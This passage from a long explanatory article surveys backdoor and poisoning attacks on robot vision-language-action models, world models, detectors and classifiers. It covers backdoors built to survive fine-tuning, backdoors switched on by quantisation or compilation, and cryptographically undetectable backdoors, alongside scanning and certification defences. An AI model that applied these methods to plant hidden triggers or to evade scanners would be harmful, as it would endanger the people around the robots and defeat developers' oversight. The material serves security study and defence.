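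The five recordings alone don't explain this improvement. Huang and colleagues also optimised the trigger object's appearance, size and position, and they controlled the training, using separate sets of adjustable weights for honest and poisoned demonstrations. In one set of tasks, the full method succeeded 86.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 20.4 per cent with an unoptimised trigger, and 68.8 per cent with the optimised trigger but a single shared set of weights, so the trigger seems to matter more than the separate weights.

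The earlier attacks used ordinary training on mixed data, which is closer to what a dishonest supplier of demonstrations could do. They rarely got the robot to finish the attacker's task, but when the trigger was present the robot failed at its own task in roughly 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 13 per cent for unpoisoned models with the same object in view. Someone who only wants to stop a robot from working may therefore need only a few bad recordings.

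The real-robot test used one arm and four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. With a blue cup in the scene, the arm completed the attacker's task of placing the cup on a plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for an unpoisoned version. Huang and colleagues give no figures for the unpoisoned robot with the cup present, so clutter may have caused some of the 72 failures, though it can't easily explain the 46 trials in which the arm put the cup on the plate.

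### Harmless recordings that turn harmful

Demonstrations are expensive to record, so some developers use world models to make more of them. A world model generates video of what might happen next from real camera frames and either a written prompt or a robot's action. A poisoned generator is one danger, as discussed earlier. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which nobody has tampered with the generator and the supplier's recordings look safe.

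The supplier uses the world model's gradients to change the video frames too slightly for people to see. A robot trained directly on these recordings would behave properly. But when the world model starts from them to generate new video, it follows the attacker's hidden instruction instead of the developer's prompt and shows a robot doing something dangerous. The altered frames are adversarial examples for the world model, whose output becomes poisoned training data for the robot.

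Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model, with nine objects that a robot could mishandle, such as a fork that it should keep out of a microwave. They generated 20 videos per object in each condition and judged the results by eye. Averaged over the nine objects, the share of videos that showed the dangerous action was:

| Camera position | Vague prompt | Specific prompt | No attack |
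|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the training data | 41.7% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
| Same as in the training data | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

Results for individual scenes differ widely from the averages. With the unfamiliar camera position and a vague prompt, the attack worked every time for a toy-box scene with a gun and 5 per cent of the time for a bottle of oil on a stove. Specific prompts help the developer, but the supplier chooses the camera position and objects, and can pick ones the world model handles badly.

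Rathbun and colleagues didn't train a vision-language-action model on the generated videos because the quality was too poor. Objects appeared from nowhere, or the robot grasped them in impossible ways. They completed the full attack only in a simple simulated navigation task, using a different world model that predicts the result of each action. There, the altered frames made the predictions fail unless the learner chose the attacker's action, so training rewarded that action. With 5 per cent of the starting frames altered, the trained program did its task as well as an unpoisoned one until the trigger appeared, and then headed for a corner. The attack on real robot training remains a proof of concept, though better world models would solve the problem of poor video quality.

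### Who could get this access?

The studies assume attackers with very different powers.

| Study | Data poisoned | What else the attacker needs | Test with real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnett and colleagues | 50% of images | Control of the loss function | 60–85% of signs hidden |
| Liao and colleagues | 10% of images and their labels | The original dataset and knowledge of the model | 57% success with cones |
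| Huang and colleagues | 1% of demonstrations | The model's weights and control of training | Attacker's task completed in 46 of 80 trials |
| Rathbun and colleagues | 5% of starting frames | The world model's weights | None |

A labelling contractor can change class labels and bounding boxes but usually can't edit the photographs to add a trigger. The contractor could instead use something that already appears in some of the photographs as the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues cite attacks that used a basketball or a particular T-shirt. A contractor could mislabel only the stop signs that have a certain kind of sticker, provided the dataset contains enough of them.

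Contributors to a public dataset can alter photographs, but the company's own annotators may label them. The contributors are then limited to attacks that don't require changing labels, such as Align. On COCO, Align hid only 32 to 38 per cent of objects, although a version with triggers of varied sizes reached 55 to 80 per cent. Supplying enough images is also an obstacle. A tenth of CULane's training set is about 8,800 images, a lot for one contributor but not for a vendor that sells a company much of its data.

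The numbers are least reassuring for robot demonstrations, because one remote operator could make five recordings in a short session. Rathbun and colleagues note that a growing number of companies sell such recordings and that there are also open collections of them. Several of these attacks need white-box knowledge of the model, but that may not be hard to get. Training a large world model takes thousands of processors, so most robot developers will probably use a public one, which the attacker can also download.

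### What screening can catch

An inspector who watches 50 of 500 demonstrations at random has a 59 per cent chance of missing all five poisoned ones. But watching all 500 is feasible, and the recordings used by Huang and colleagues show a robot picking up a cup after being told to move something else. Rathbun and colleagues regard such poisoned demonstrations as trivial to spot. Their own attack gets past this kind of inspection, so a developer who uses a world model should also review the videos it generates. They found existing automatic filters unreliable or useless for this.

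Poisoned photographs are harder to find. Liao and colleagues ran three programs designed to detect image manipulation, and none flagged more than 2.8 per cent of their poisoned images. A vision-language model asked to look for anomalies found 6 of 100 poisoned images with cones and 3 of 100 with mud. None of these checks used the labels. In the shifting attack, the false labels lie 60 pixels away from the painted lines, so comparing them with a second annotator's labels would probably catch many more poisoned images.

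Another kind of screening looks for the trigger's trace in the trained model, as a direction in which small changes to the pixels affect the loss unusually sharply. In Granziol's theory, the strength of this trace is

(r² / ℓ⁴) × (shift in the output)²

where r is the distance between the poisoned examples and the input with the trigger, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If r is very small compared with ℓ, the output can shift a great deal while the trace almost disappears. In tests on deep networks, the backdoor began to work at lower poisoning rates than those at which the trace became visible. A penalty on sharp responses to pixel changes weakened the backdoors, but it always reduced ordinary accuracy as well.

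### Certificates against poisoning

A certificate against poisoning sets a limit on the damage that any change to a given number of training examples could do. One method splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. Altering one photograph affects one part and so at most one vote. If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for "stop sign", an attacker who alters up to 199 photographs can't change the result. However, each model is trained on only a thousandth of the data, and the robot has to run all of them.

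Sosnin and colleagues certify ordinary training of a single model. They write all the training steps as one large optimisation problem, in which the solver searches for the changes to up to n examples that cause the most error. If the solver finishes, it has found the worst possible attack of this kind. If it runs out of time, it still gives a valid but looser limit on the harm such an attack can do.

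The experiments used single-layer models and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove the exact answer within an hour for up to five false labels, but not for six. The guarantee also holds only for one random starting point and one order of the training examples. Earlier methods make approximations at each training step and can handle larger networks, but they could not guarantee any accuracy above zero on these small datasets.

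A stop-sign detector with millions of weights and a million training photographs is far too large for the exact method. To cover backdoors, the solver would also have to consider every trigger an attacker might add at run time. Sosnin and colleagues explain how to include these triggers but didn't test it. For classifiers, the masks described earlier offer a partial substitute. PatchCleanser's proof doesn't depend on how the model got its weights, so on the images it certifies, no trigger that fits within the allowed patch can change the answer.

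## Does a backdoor in a downloaded model survive the work done on it?

A supplier who uploads a pretrained model with a backdoor can't control how others modify it. The delivery-robot company will fine-tune the model on its own clean photographs, round its weights to 8 bits and compile it for the robot's processor, and each step changes the numbers that carry the backdoor. The traffic-sign classifier in BadNets kept part of its backdoor after retraining on Swedish signs, although the backdoor wasn't designed to survive retraining. Researchers have since designed some backdoors to survive fine-tuning and others to start working only after compression or compilation.

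### Why clean data may leave a backdoor alone

None of the company's fine-tuning images contains the trigger, so nothing in the loss penalises the model's response to it. Suppose a filter responds only to a yellow square and outputs exactly zero on every clean photograph. The gradient for a weight that reads this filter is the filter's output multiplied by another number, so it is also zero, and the weight stays where the attacker left it. (Some training recipes shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would slowly wear the backdoor down.)

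Real filters usually respond to many patterns besides a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning adjusts them for reasons unrelated to the trigger. How long the backdoor lasts therefore depends largely on how far fine-tuning happens to move the weights that carry it.

Researchers have tested this on vision-language-action models. *BadVLA* (2025) describes the first backdoor attack made for these models. Its first stage trains only the layers that process the camera image, and minimises

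average of |f(x) − f₀(x)|² − α × average of |f(x with trigger) − f(x)|²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers, or features, the model computes from the input x, f₀ is the original model, and α balances the two terms. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second pushes the features of images with the trigger far away. In the test, the similarity between the two sets of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

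The second stage freezes the image layers and trains the rest of the model on clean data, so the rest never learns to handle the strange features. When the trigger appears, the arm typically starts normally, then drifts away from its target. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four groups, the model completed at least 93 per cent of tasks without the trigger and at most 5 per cent with it.

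*BadVLA* also reports that the backdoor survives retraining. A model trained on one group of tasks could do none of the tasks in the other three groups. After retraining on a new group, it completed 70 to 100 per cent of that group's tasks, and the attack's success rate was still 71 to 100 per cent.

### Hiding the backdoor where fine-tuning barely reaches

A later team got a much lower figure for the same attack. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), who are not the MRCert team, fine-tuned BadVLA models on clean LIBERO data, and the attack's average score dropped to 31.7 per cent. They then built an attack called INFUSE to avoid this drop.

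They first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks to see which parts changed least. For each part, they measured the average change in its weights, the same average with more emphasis on weights that strongly affect the loss, and the change in the part's output for the same inputs. The vision and language backbones, and the layer that connects them, changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the arm's movements and read its current position. This is plausible, because a new task usually needs new movements, while the objects and instructions stay much the same.

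INFUSE freezes the parts of the model that fine-tuning would change and trains only the stable parts, using a mixture of ordinary and poisoned demonstrations. To make the poisoned ones, Zhou and colleagues put a trigger object, such as a blue mug, into simulated scenes and recorded the robot arm doing the wrong thing. The attacker then releases the model, and the user fine-tunes all of it on clean data.

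| Test after clean fine-tuning | Unattacked model, tasks completed with trigger in view | INFUSE model, tasks completed with trigger in view | INFUSE score | BadVLA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA model | 95.4% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO, π0.5 model | 96.3% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SimplerEnv (another simulator), SpatialVLA model | 42.6% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| Real arm, OpenVLA model | 29.0% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

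The choice of which parts of the model to change accounts for most of the effect. Zhou and colleagues found that the score on LIBERO after fine-tuning was 42.2 per cent when poisoned training could change every part of the model, but 10.8 per cent when they confined the same kind of training to the parts that fine-tuning changes most.

The two sets of BadVLA results may differ because the users retrained different layers. The attack hides its backdoor in the image layers and freezes those layers during its own second stage. If they also stayed frozen during the later retraining, clean data could not have overwritten the backdoor. An ordinary user has no reason to freeze them. This explanation is only a guess, because the two teams also planted the backdoor on different LIBERO tasks.

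### What the success score measures

Both papers use the same formula for attack success:

score = (1 − A_trigger / C_trigger) × (A_clean / C_clean), with a maximum of 1

A is the share of tasks the attacked model completes, and C is the share an unattacked model completes. Both are measured with and without the trigger in view. In one LIBERO group, the model attacked with INFUSE completed 2.0 per cent of tasks with the trigger and 95.6 per cent without it, while the unattacked model completed 96.2 per cent and 96.9 per cent. The score is (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6 per cent. It is roughly the share of the robot's normal successes that the trigger prevents.

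This matters most for the real arm, which failed most of its attempts even without an attack. Its three tasks were to knock an object over, cover one with a towel and put one in a box. With no trigger in view, the unattacked model succeeded in 29.3 per cent of attempts and the INFUSE model in 28.3 per cent. With the trigger in view, the INFUSE model's success rate fell by 23 percentage points to 5.3 per cent. About 95 of every 100 attempts with the trigger failed, but about 71 would have failed anyway. The backdoor clearly survived, but a score of 79.8 per cent makes the effect sound larger than it would look to someone watching the arm.

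The formula can also give a positive score to a backdoor that no longer works. In one comparison, a model completed 77.5 per cent of tasks with the trigger and 76.0 per cent without it, so the trigger did no harm. The backdoor still scored 15.3 per cent, because the model had become worse in general and the formula compares it with a healthy model. Some of BadVLA's remaining score after fine-tuning probably has the same cause. The score counts only failures, so it can't show whether the arm did anything the attacker had chosen.

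Zhou and colleagues say INFUSE survives arbitrary fine-tuning, which goes beyond their evidence. They chose the stable parts by measuring fine-tuning on the same four LIBERO groups they later used for testing. A developer who retrained the vision layers harder than usual might remove more of the backdoor.

Longer retraining may help less than a developer would hope. In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked π0, a model that turns random noise into a smooth movement over a series of steps. They corrupted only the early part of that process and used an upside-down cup as the trigger, and an upright cup rarely set the backdoor off. Then they fine-tuned the model on clean data:

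| Fine-tuning steps | Failures with trigger, LIBERO-Goal | Failures with trigger, LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72.8% |
| 3,000 | 86.7% | 64.7% |
| 5,000 | 69.8% | 58.2% |
| 10,000 | 67.7% | 55.6% |

Doubling the training from 5,000 to 10,000 steps removed only two or three more points. The model fails about 5 per cent of these tasks without any trigger, so the backdoor accounts for most of the remaining failures.

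Software agents seem to have the same problem. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoors in a downloaded language model still worked in agents that use tools or browse the web, even after fine-tuning on clean data. It also found that reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing tasks, improved its ordinary work but did not remove the backdoor.

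### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Each of these teams chose its own models and triggers. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran nine attacks on three vision-language-action models, using the same LIBERO tasks and poisoning 4 per cent of the demonstrations for every backdoor.

The success of run-time attacks depended heavily on the model. An adversarial patch called TMA made OpenVLA fail every task, but SpatialVLA failed only 54.7 per cent and π0-fast 24.8 per cent. BadVLA's triggers caused an average failure rate of at least 98 per cent on each of the three models. A backdoor attacker has an advantage because they train the model that the victim will use. The BadVLA figures were measured before any clean fine-tuning by a user.

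Making the arm carry out a chosen sequence of movements was harder. Li and colleagues' own attack, BackdoorVLA, does this when an object is in view and the instruction contains a certain word. It worked in 58.4 per cent of simulated trials on average.

Li and colleagues also tested three of the attacks on a real arm running π0-fast. BackdoorVLA succeeded 50 per cent of the time. TabVLA, a backdoor that makes the gripper open, succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent in simulation on the same model, so simulated rates can be a poor guide to physical ones. With a printed TMA patch in view, the arm failed 42.5 per cent of its tasks. Most of these failures may be ordinary, because the arm with BackdoorVLA installed failed 40 per cent of tasks with no trigger present. Li and colleagues warn that counting failures mixes the attack's effect with the model's own mistakes.

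### A planner built on a poisoned model

A company may also leave a downloaded model's weights unchanged and train a new component on top of it. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) tested whether a backdoor carries over to the new component. They used VaViM, a driving world model that predicts the next frames of a front-camera video, and VaVAM, a planner that turns VaViM's internal features into a path for the car.

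Researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four consecutive frames of ordinary driving video. They left the next four frames, which the world model had to predict, unedited and so without the rider. This trained the model to predict that a rider in yellow would vanish. They poisoned 5 per cent of the clips this way, then froze the world model and trained the planner only on correct driving.

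When the rider was in all four frames, the world model predicted a road without the rider in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for a model fine-tuned on clean video. In 86.2 per cent of cases, the rider vanished from the prediction and the planner also kept going when it should have slowed or stopped, compared with 12.5 per cent for the clean model. Standard measures of video quality and planning on ordinary scenes showed no obvious damage, so a developer who checked only those would have accepted the model.

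A rider in blue set off the whole chain in 24.6 per cent of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4 per cent, so a thorough tester might find the backdoor by accident. The evidence is also limited to one planner, edited video and predicted paths. The planner did not drive a car in these tests, even in a simulator. The appendix lists only 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5 per cent setting, which is few for rates quoted to a tenth of a per cent. The attackers poisoned the world model's fine-tuning data, while the planner's developer used clean data. A company that downloaded the finished world model would be in the same position as that developer.

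### When rounding switches a backdoor on

Compression can also activate a backdoor that did nothing before. Rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 8 bits moves each one by up to about 0.004, so many slightly different full-precision models compress to the same file. An attacker can look for a compressed model with a working backdoor and a full-precision model that rounds to it but whose backdoor is inactive, then publish the full-precision one.

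Small rounding errors in a network's weights can add up, as tiny pixel changes do. Suppose the trigger switches on 1,000 inputs to one unit, each with a value of 1, while ordinary images leave those inputs at zero. When compression rounds the weights, random errors mostly cancel out and shift the unit's total by about 0.07. But if the attacker has set each weight 0.003 below the value it will round to, the errors all add up and raise the total by 3. On ordinary images, the unit behaves the same before and after compression.

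*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) tests how reduced precision affects backdoors in classifiers of small images. In one model, an ordinary backdoor worked 94.9 per cent of the time at full precision. A second model, trained so that its backdoor would depend on rounding, had about the same accuracy as the first and became vulnerable only at reduced precision. At 8 bits, both backdoors worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

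Attackers typically tailor such a model to a known compression method, but some have tried to rely less on knowing the method. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) cites PQBackdoor, an attack meant to work across compression methods. It also cites work on language models in which compression alone caused harmful behaviour, with no trigger in the input. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small file of extra weights for an existing language model, and doesn't know how the victim will compress it. The same paper cites an attack in which the user's own fine-tuning activates dormant behaviour in a model that looked harmless. Vision-language-action models contain language models, so these methods might also work on robots, but this needs separate testing.

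*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) considers a backdoor added by a compromised compression tool, in which case the model's supplier may be innocent. When a weight lies between two allowed values, the tool can round it up or down, and it chooses the directions that together create a backdoor. It chooses them using the calibration images that users normally supply. The original model stays unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor.

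### The same sum in a different order

A compiler can change a model's answers without deliberately reducing precision. Compilers reorder and merge operations to make a network run faster, and because computers round the result of every addition, the order can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, since numbers of that size are stored in steps of eight. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

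In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how compiling a model changes its outputs, using three widely used compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The compiled models' outputs always differed slightly from the originals', usually by less than a millionth, but the predicted labels were identical on 100 random test images for each model, so the differences don't matter for a normal model.

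The attack exploits small numerical differences between the original model and its compiled version. The attacker sets a threshold inside the network so that, when the trigger is in the image, the original model's value falls just short of it and the compiled model's value just passes it. The attacker also trains later layers to turn that small difference into a different label. The compiler is genuine and unmodified.

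On six image classifiers, the trigger did no better than chance before compilation. Afterwards it produced the attacker's label on 96.6 to 100 per cent of test images, depending on the model, compiler and processor. Four backdoor detectors had found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. The attack also worked with TensorRT, a compiler for NVIDIA graphics processors.

A sticker on a real sign would probably not set off this backdoor. In the tests, the trigger was a small square pasted digitally into a corner of the image, so its pixels had the same values every time. A camera records a printed square slightly differently in each frame, and these variations would be far larger than the shift of a millionth that the attack depends on. Backdoors activated by quantisation rely on much larger shifts, so a physical trigger seems more realistic for them.

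Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository. For 31 of them, they found inputs that the model labeled differently after it was compiled. They searched for these inputs by making the model's top two answers almost equal. The result is a reason to expect a model and its compiled version to disagree occasionally, but it doesn't mean that the 31 models contain planted backdoors.

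### Testing the file that will run

The company fine-tunes the model before compressing and compiling it, so a supplier's backdoor has to survive fine-tuning first. Fine-tuning could break a backdoor that depends on rounding if it moves the weights enough to change how they round. Smaller changes would disappear in the rounding, leaving the compressed file as the attacker intended. A threshold set to within a millionth is more fragile, and almost any retraining of the layers before it would disrupt it. However, Chen and colleagues put their threshold near the start of the network, and developers often freeze the first layers when they fine-tune.

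A test that finds no backdoor in the downloaded model therefore doesn't cover the version on the robot. According to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the overwhelming majority of backdoor defence tests use full-precision models, although compression to 8 or even 4 bits is now standard. Even a test of a compiled model can miss a backdoor if the robot uses a different compiler or processor. Chen and colleagues aimed one attack at a single compiler on a graphics card, where it succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. In the other five combinations of compiler and processor, the trigger worked about 10.8 per cent of the time, close to chance for ten classes.

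Comparing the original network with the compiled binary on ordinary images, as suggested earlier for finding conversion errors, wouldn't expose this attack either, because the two versions agreed on at least 99.9 per cent of clean images. The tester has to run images with possible triggers through the final file on the robot's own processor. This is harder than testing the original, because a compiled model usually can't compute the gradients that would guide a search for the trigger. A new compiler version or a different chip can change the order of the arithmetic again, so the company would have to repeat the test after each change.

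## Can a buyer find a backdoor and remove it?

The delivery-robot company can test its finished stop-sign detector for a backdoor only if it knows which triggers to try. A dishonest supplier won't reveal the trigger, which could be anything from a yellow square to a traffic cone. But the company has the downloaded model's weights and some clean photographs, and researchers have spent years trying to find backdoors with little more than that.

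The largest test of their methods was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor.) The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a buyer much like the robot company. The buyer receives a finished model from a third party and can't see how it was trained.

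### Hidden models and sealed scanners

Teams from universities and companies wrote scanners, programs that take a model and return the probability that it has a backdoor. NIST built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. In each round of the competition, it published some models for the teams to practise on and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection, so nobody could examine the hidden models or adjust a scanner by hand. Teams could submit about twice a day, which might have let them gradually fit their scanners to the hidden test set, so NIST held back another set to check for this.

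The first rounds used image classifiers trained on traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some were colour filters over the whole picture. NIST also put triggers on other classes of sign and labelled those images correctly, so that the model learned exactly when the trigger should work. In the object-detection rounds, triggers could delete a box, add one, move one or change its class. In one example picture of a herd of zebras, the detector misses only the zebra with a patch on it.

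TrojAI eventually settled on a measure called AUC. It is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best results that Reese and colleagues list for the two main methods are:

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, June 2020 to February 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 | Not listed |
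| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

### Looking for oddities in the weights

Weight analysis treats the model as a table of numbers and never shows it an image. A typical scanner works like this:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. For each layer of each model, compute summary statistics, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
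3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these statistics.
4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model and read off the classifier's score.

A simpler version needs no collection of models. If a trigger makes a classifier give the same wrong answer for every kind of image, the class the attacker chose has to accept a much wider range of features than the others do. In many networks this leaves unusually large positive weights in that class's row of the final layer. Suppose nine of ten rows add up to between 4.1 and 4.9 and the tenth adds up to 9.6. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap to the nearest value by the full range:

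(9.6 − 4.9) / (9.6 − 4.1) ≈ 0.85

The usual cut-off for ten values is about 0.47, so the tenth row stands out clearly. A backdoor that affects only stop signs might be less obvious.

A trained scanner can usually check a model quickly, but the task becomes harder as models grow. A backdoor in a small network requires a few large changes to the weights, while a large network can spread it over many small ones. A larger network also produces more statistics, so the scanner needs more example models to learn which of them matter. Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell with model size when the task and trigger stayed the same, though they warn that differences between architectures complicate the comparison. Spare capacity also helps the attacker, because a large general-purpose network used only to find stop signs has many weights that the task barely uses.

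A backdoor can be easier to find if the supplier fine-tuned a well-known public model, because the buyer can subtract the original weights and examine only the differences. Models trained from random weights have no such reference point, and their internal units can appear in any order. Sorting the weights by size before comparing models partly solves the ordering problem. On one set of traffic-sign models trained from scratch, sorting raised AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. Sorting made detection worse on fine-tuned models, because the positions of the weights held useful information. For one architecture, AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

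### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the attacker's work backwards. It resembles the search for an adversarial patch, but the scanner also tries to make the patch as small as possible:

find the m and p that minimise the average of L(f_w((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ × (size of m)

Here p is a pattern, m is a mask that sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, t is the wrong class the scanner is trying to produce, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The scanner takes some clean images, uses the gradient to find a small pattern that makes the model classify them all as t, and repeats the search for every other class. Normally, a pattern has to cover much of a sign to make any sign look like a speed-limit sign to the model. If a small square is enough for one class and no other, that class is probably the attacker's target.

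Search time rises quickly when a trigger may affect only one class. With 100 classes there are 9,900 pairs of true and false labels, and at one minute a pair the search would take almost a week. K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, starts on many labels and then spends most of its time on those whose trigger is small or shrinking fast. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods.

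Object detectors are harder still to scan, because each image has many candidate boxes and the trigger could affect any of them. Earlier scanners adapted for object detectors took an average of 50 hours per model in a round where the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN first picks the pairs of classes that look most suspicious. It then optimises a polygon-shaped patch near an object, starting with all the candidate boxes and gradually keeping only those that move most towards the false class. The scan takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 object detectors from two TrojAI rounds, ODSCAN correctly classified 94 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent for the adapted scanners.

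Finding a small patch that fools a model doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since clean models can be fooled by such patches too. Reese and colleagues call some of these weaknesses "natural trojans", which caused many false alarms. Natural and planted triggers can be difficult to tell apart by how often they work. An adversarial patch can fool a clean object detector more than half the time, while the scanner's imperfect copy of a real trigger may work only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in the false boxes. Another method, Ex-Ray, checks whether the recovered pattern merely adds features that normally distinguish the two classes, in which case it is probably natural.

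The company can print a recovered trigger, stick it on a sign and photograph it, which it can't do with a score from weight analysis. But what the trigger depicts may not be obvious. One TrojAI team used an image generator to make recovered triggers clearer and entered the results in a competition where 100 people had to pick the real trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time, but a strawberry only 17 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

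### Why scanners fail on unfamiliar models

The object-detection round of August 2022 used two architectures and one dataset, while the next, in February 2023, used three architectures and several datasets. Between these rounds, one weight-analysis method fell from an AUC of 0.96 to 0.52, close to chance, even though its designers had models from the new round to train on. A classifier trained on weight statistics learns whatever separates the clean models from the backdoored ones in its training set. A slight effect of the backdoor can be enough when those models are otherwise similar, but ordinary differences between more varied models can easily hide it.

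NIST also tested scanners from three early image-classification rounds on models from the other two rounds. Several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although the Purdue team's entries became more general as the programme went on. A later analysis found that many scanners still worked well when the architecture or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training, neither of which a buyer usually knows for a downloaded model.

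Trigger inversion has a different weakness, because it must assume what the trigger looks like and does, at least in part. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ODSCAN on backdoors in which one trigger affects the whole scene. The trigger makes every object vanish, gives every object the same false label, or fills the picture with objects that don't exist. ODSCAN missed all 216 backdoored models. It looks for one class turning into another, but two of these attacks affect every class and the third has no particular target. It also assumes a patch of a single colour, so it couldn't reconstruct a chessboard pattern. More than tripling the number of search steps didn't help.

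Wang and colleagues' own scanner, DistScan, checks the mix of classes a detector predicts instead of searching for a trigger. An object detector proposes many boxes before the software discards duplicates, and the classes of these raw boxes tend to follow the mix of objects in the training data. If a tenth of the training objects were bicycles, roughly a tenth of the raw boxes will be labeled as bicycles. They found that a backdoor disturbs this mix, even on clean images. DistScan counts the classes of the raw boxes on a few hundred clean images and measures how far their proportions are from those in the training data.

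DistScan averaged about 97 per cent accuracy across 288 models. That figure is probably optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on those same models. On 360 other models with different attacks and architectures, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan also needs to know how often each class appeared in the training data. The buyer would normally get these frequencies from the supplier, and a dishonest supplier could adjust them to match the backdoored model.

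Attackers can adapt to scanners as well. A TrojAI team at Indiana University designed GRASP, which changes how a model responds near its trigger so that a gradient search is less likely to find the trigger. An attacker can also train the model to react only to an exact pattern, so that a scanner's rough copy won't activate the backdoor. Such a backdoor could fail on a street, because a camera never records a sticker exactly as printed.

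### Most alarms could be false

Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. Nobody knows the share among models on public repositories, but it is presumably far lower. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has one, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If the scanner checks 100,000 models, the results will be:

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
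| Flagged | 90 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 89,910 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged models have a backdoor, which is fewer than 1 in 100. In a collection like TrojAI's, 9 in 10 of the models flagged by the same scanner would have one.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of clean models. TrojAI's test sets were too small to confirm a rate that low. The hidden test set for the February 2023 object-detection round had 185 models, perhaps 90 of them clean. A scanner that raised no false alarms on 90 clean models might still have a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

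Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help if the two made unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates, the share of correct alarms would rise from 0.9 to 7.5 per cent. Reese and colleagues found that combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. But a clean model with a natural weakness could easily trigger a false alarm from both scanners.

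A false alarm may do the robot company little harm. If the company has several pretrained models to choose from, it can discard a flagged one without finding out whether the alarm was real. A scan that finds nothing is also useful, because in this example it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. That figure assumes the scanner catches 90 per cent of the backdoors that attackers actually use, and ODSCAN's failure on whole-scene triggers shows that such an assumption can be badly wrong.

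### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary model, which then reads part of each input as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A buyer who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find any difference. Secure signatures exist as long as there are one-way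 functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The method works with any model, but a buyer who opens the file may notice the added signature check.

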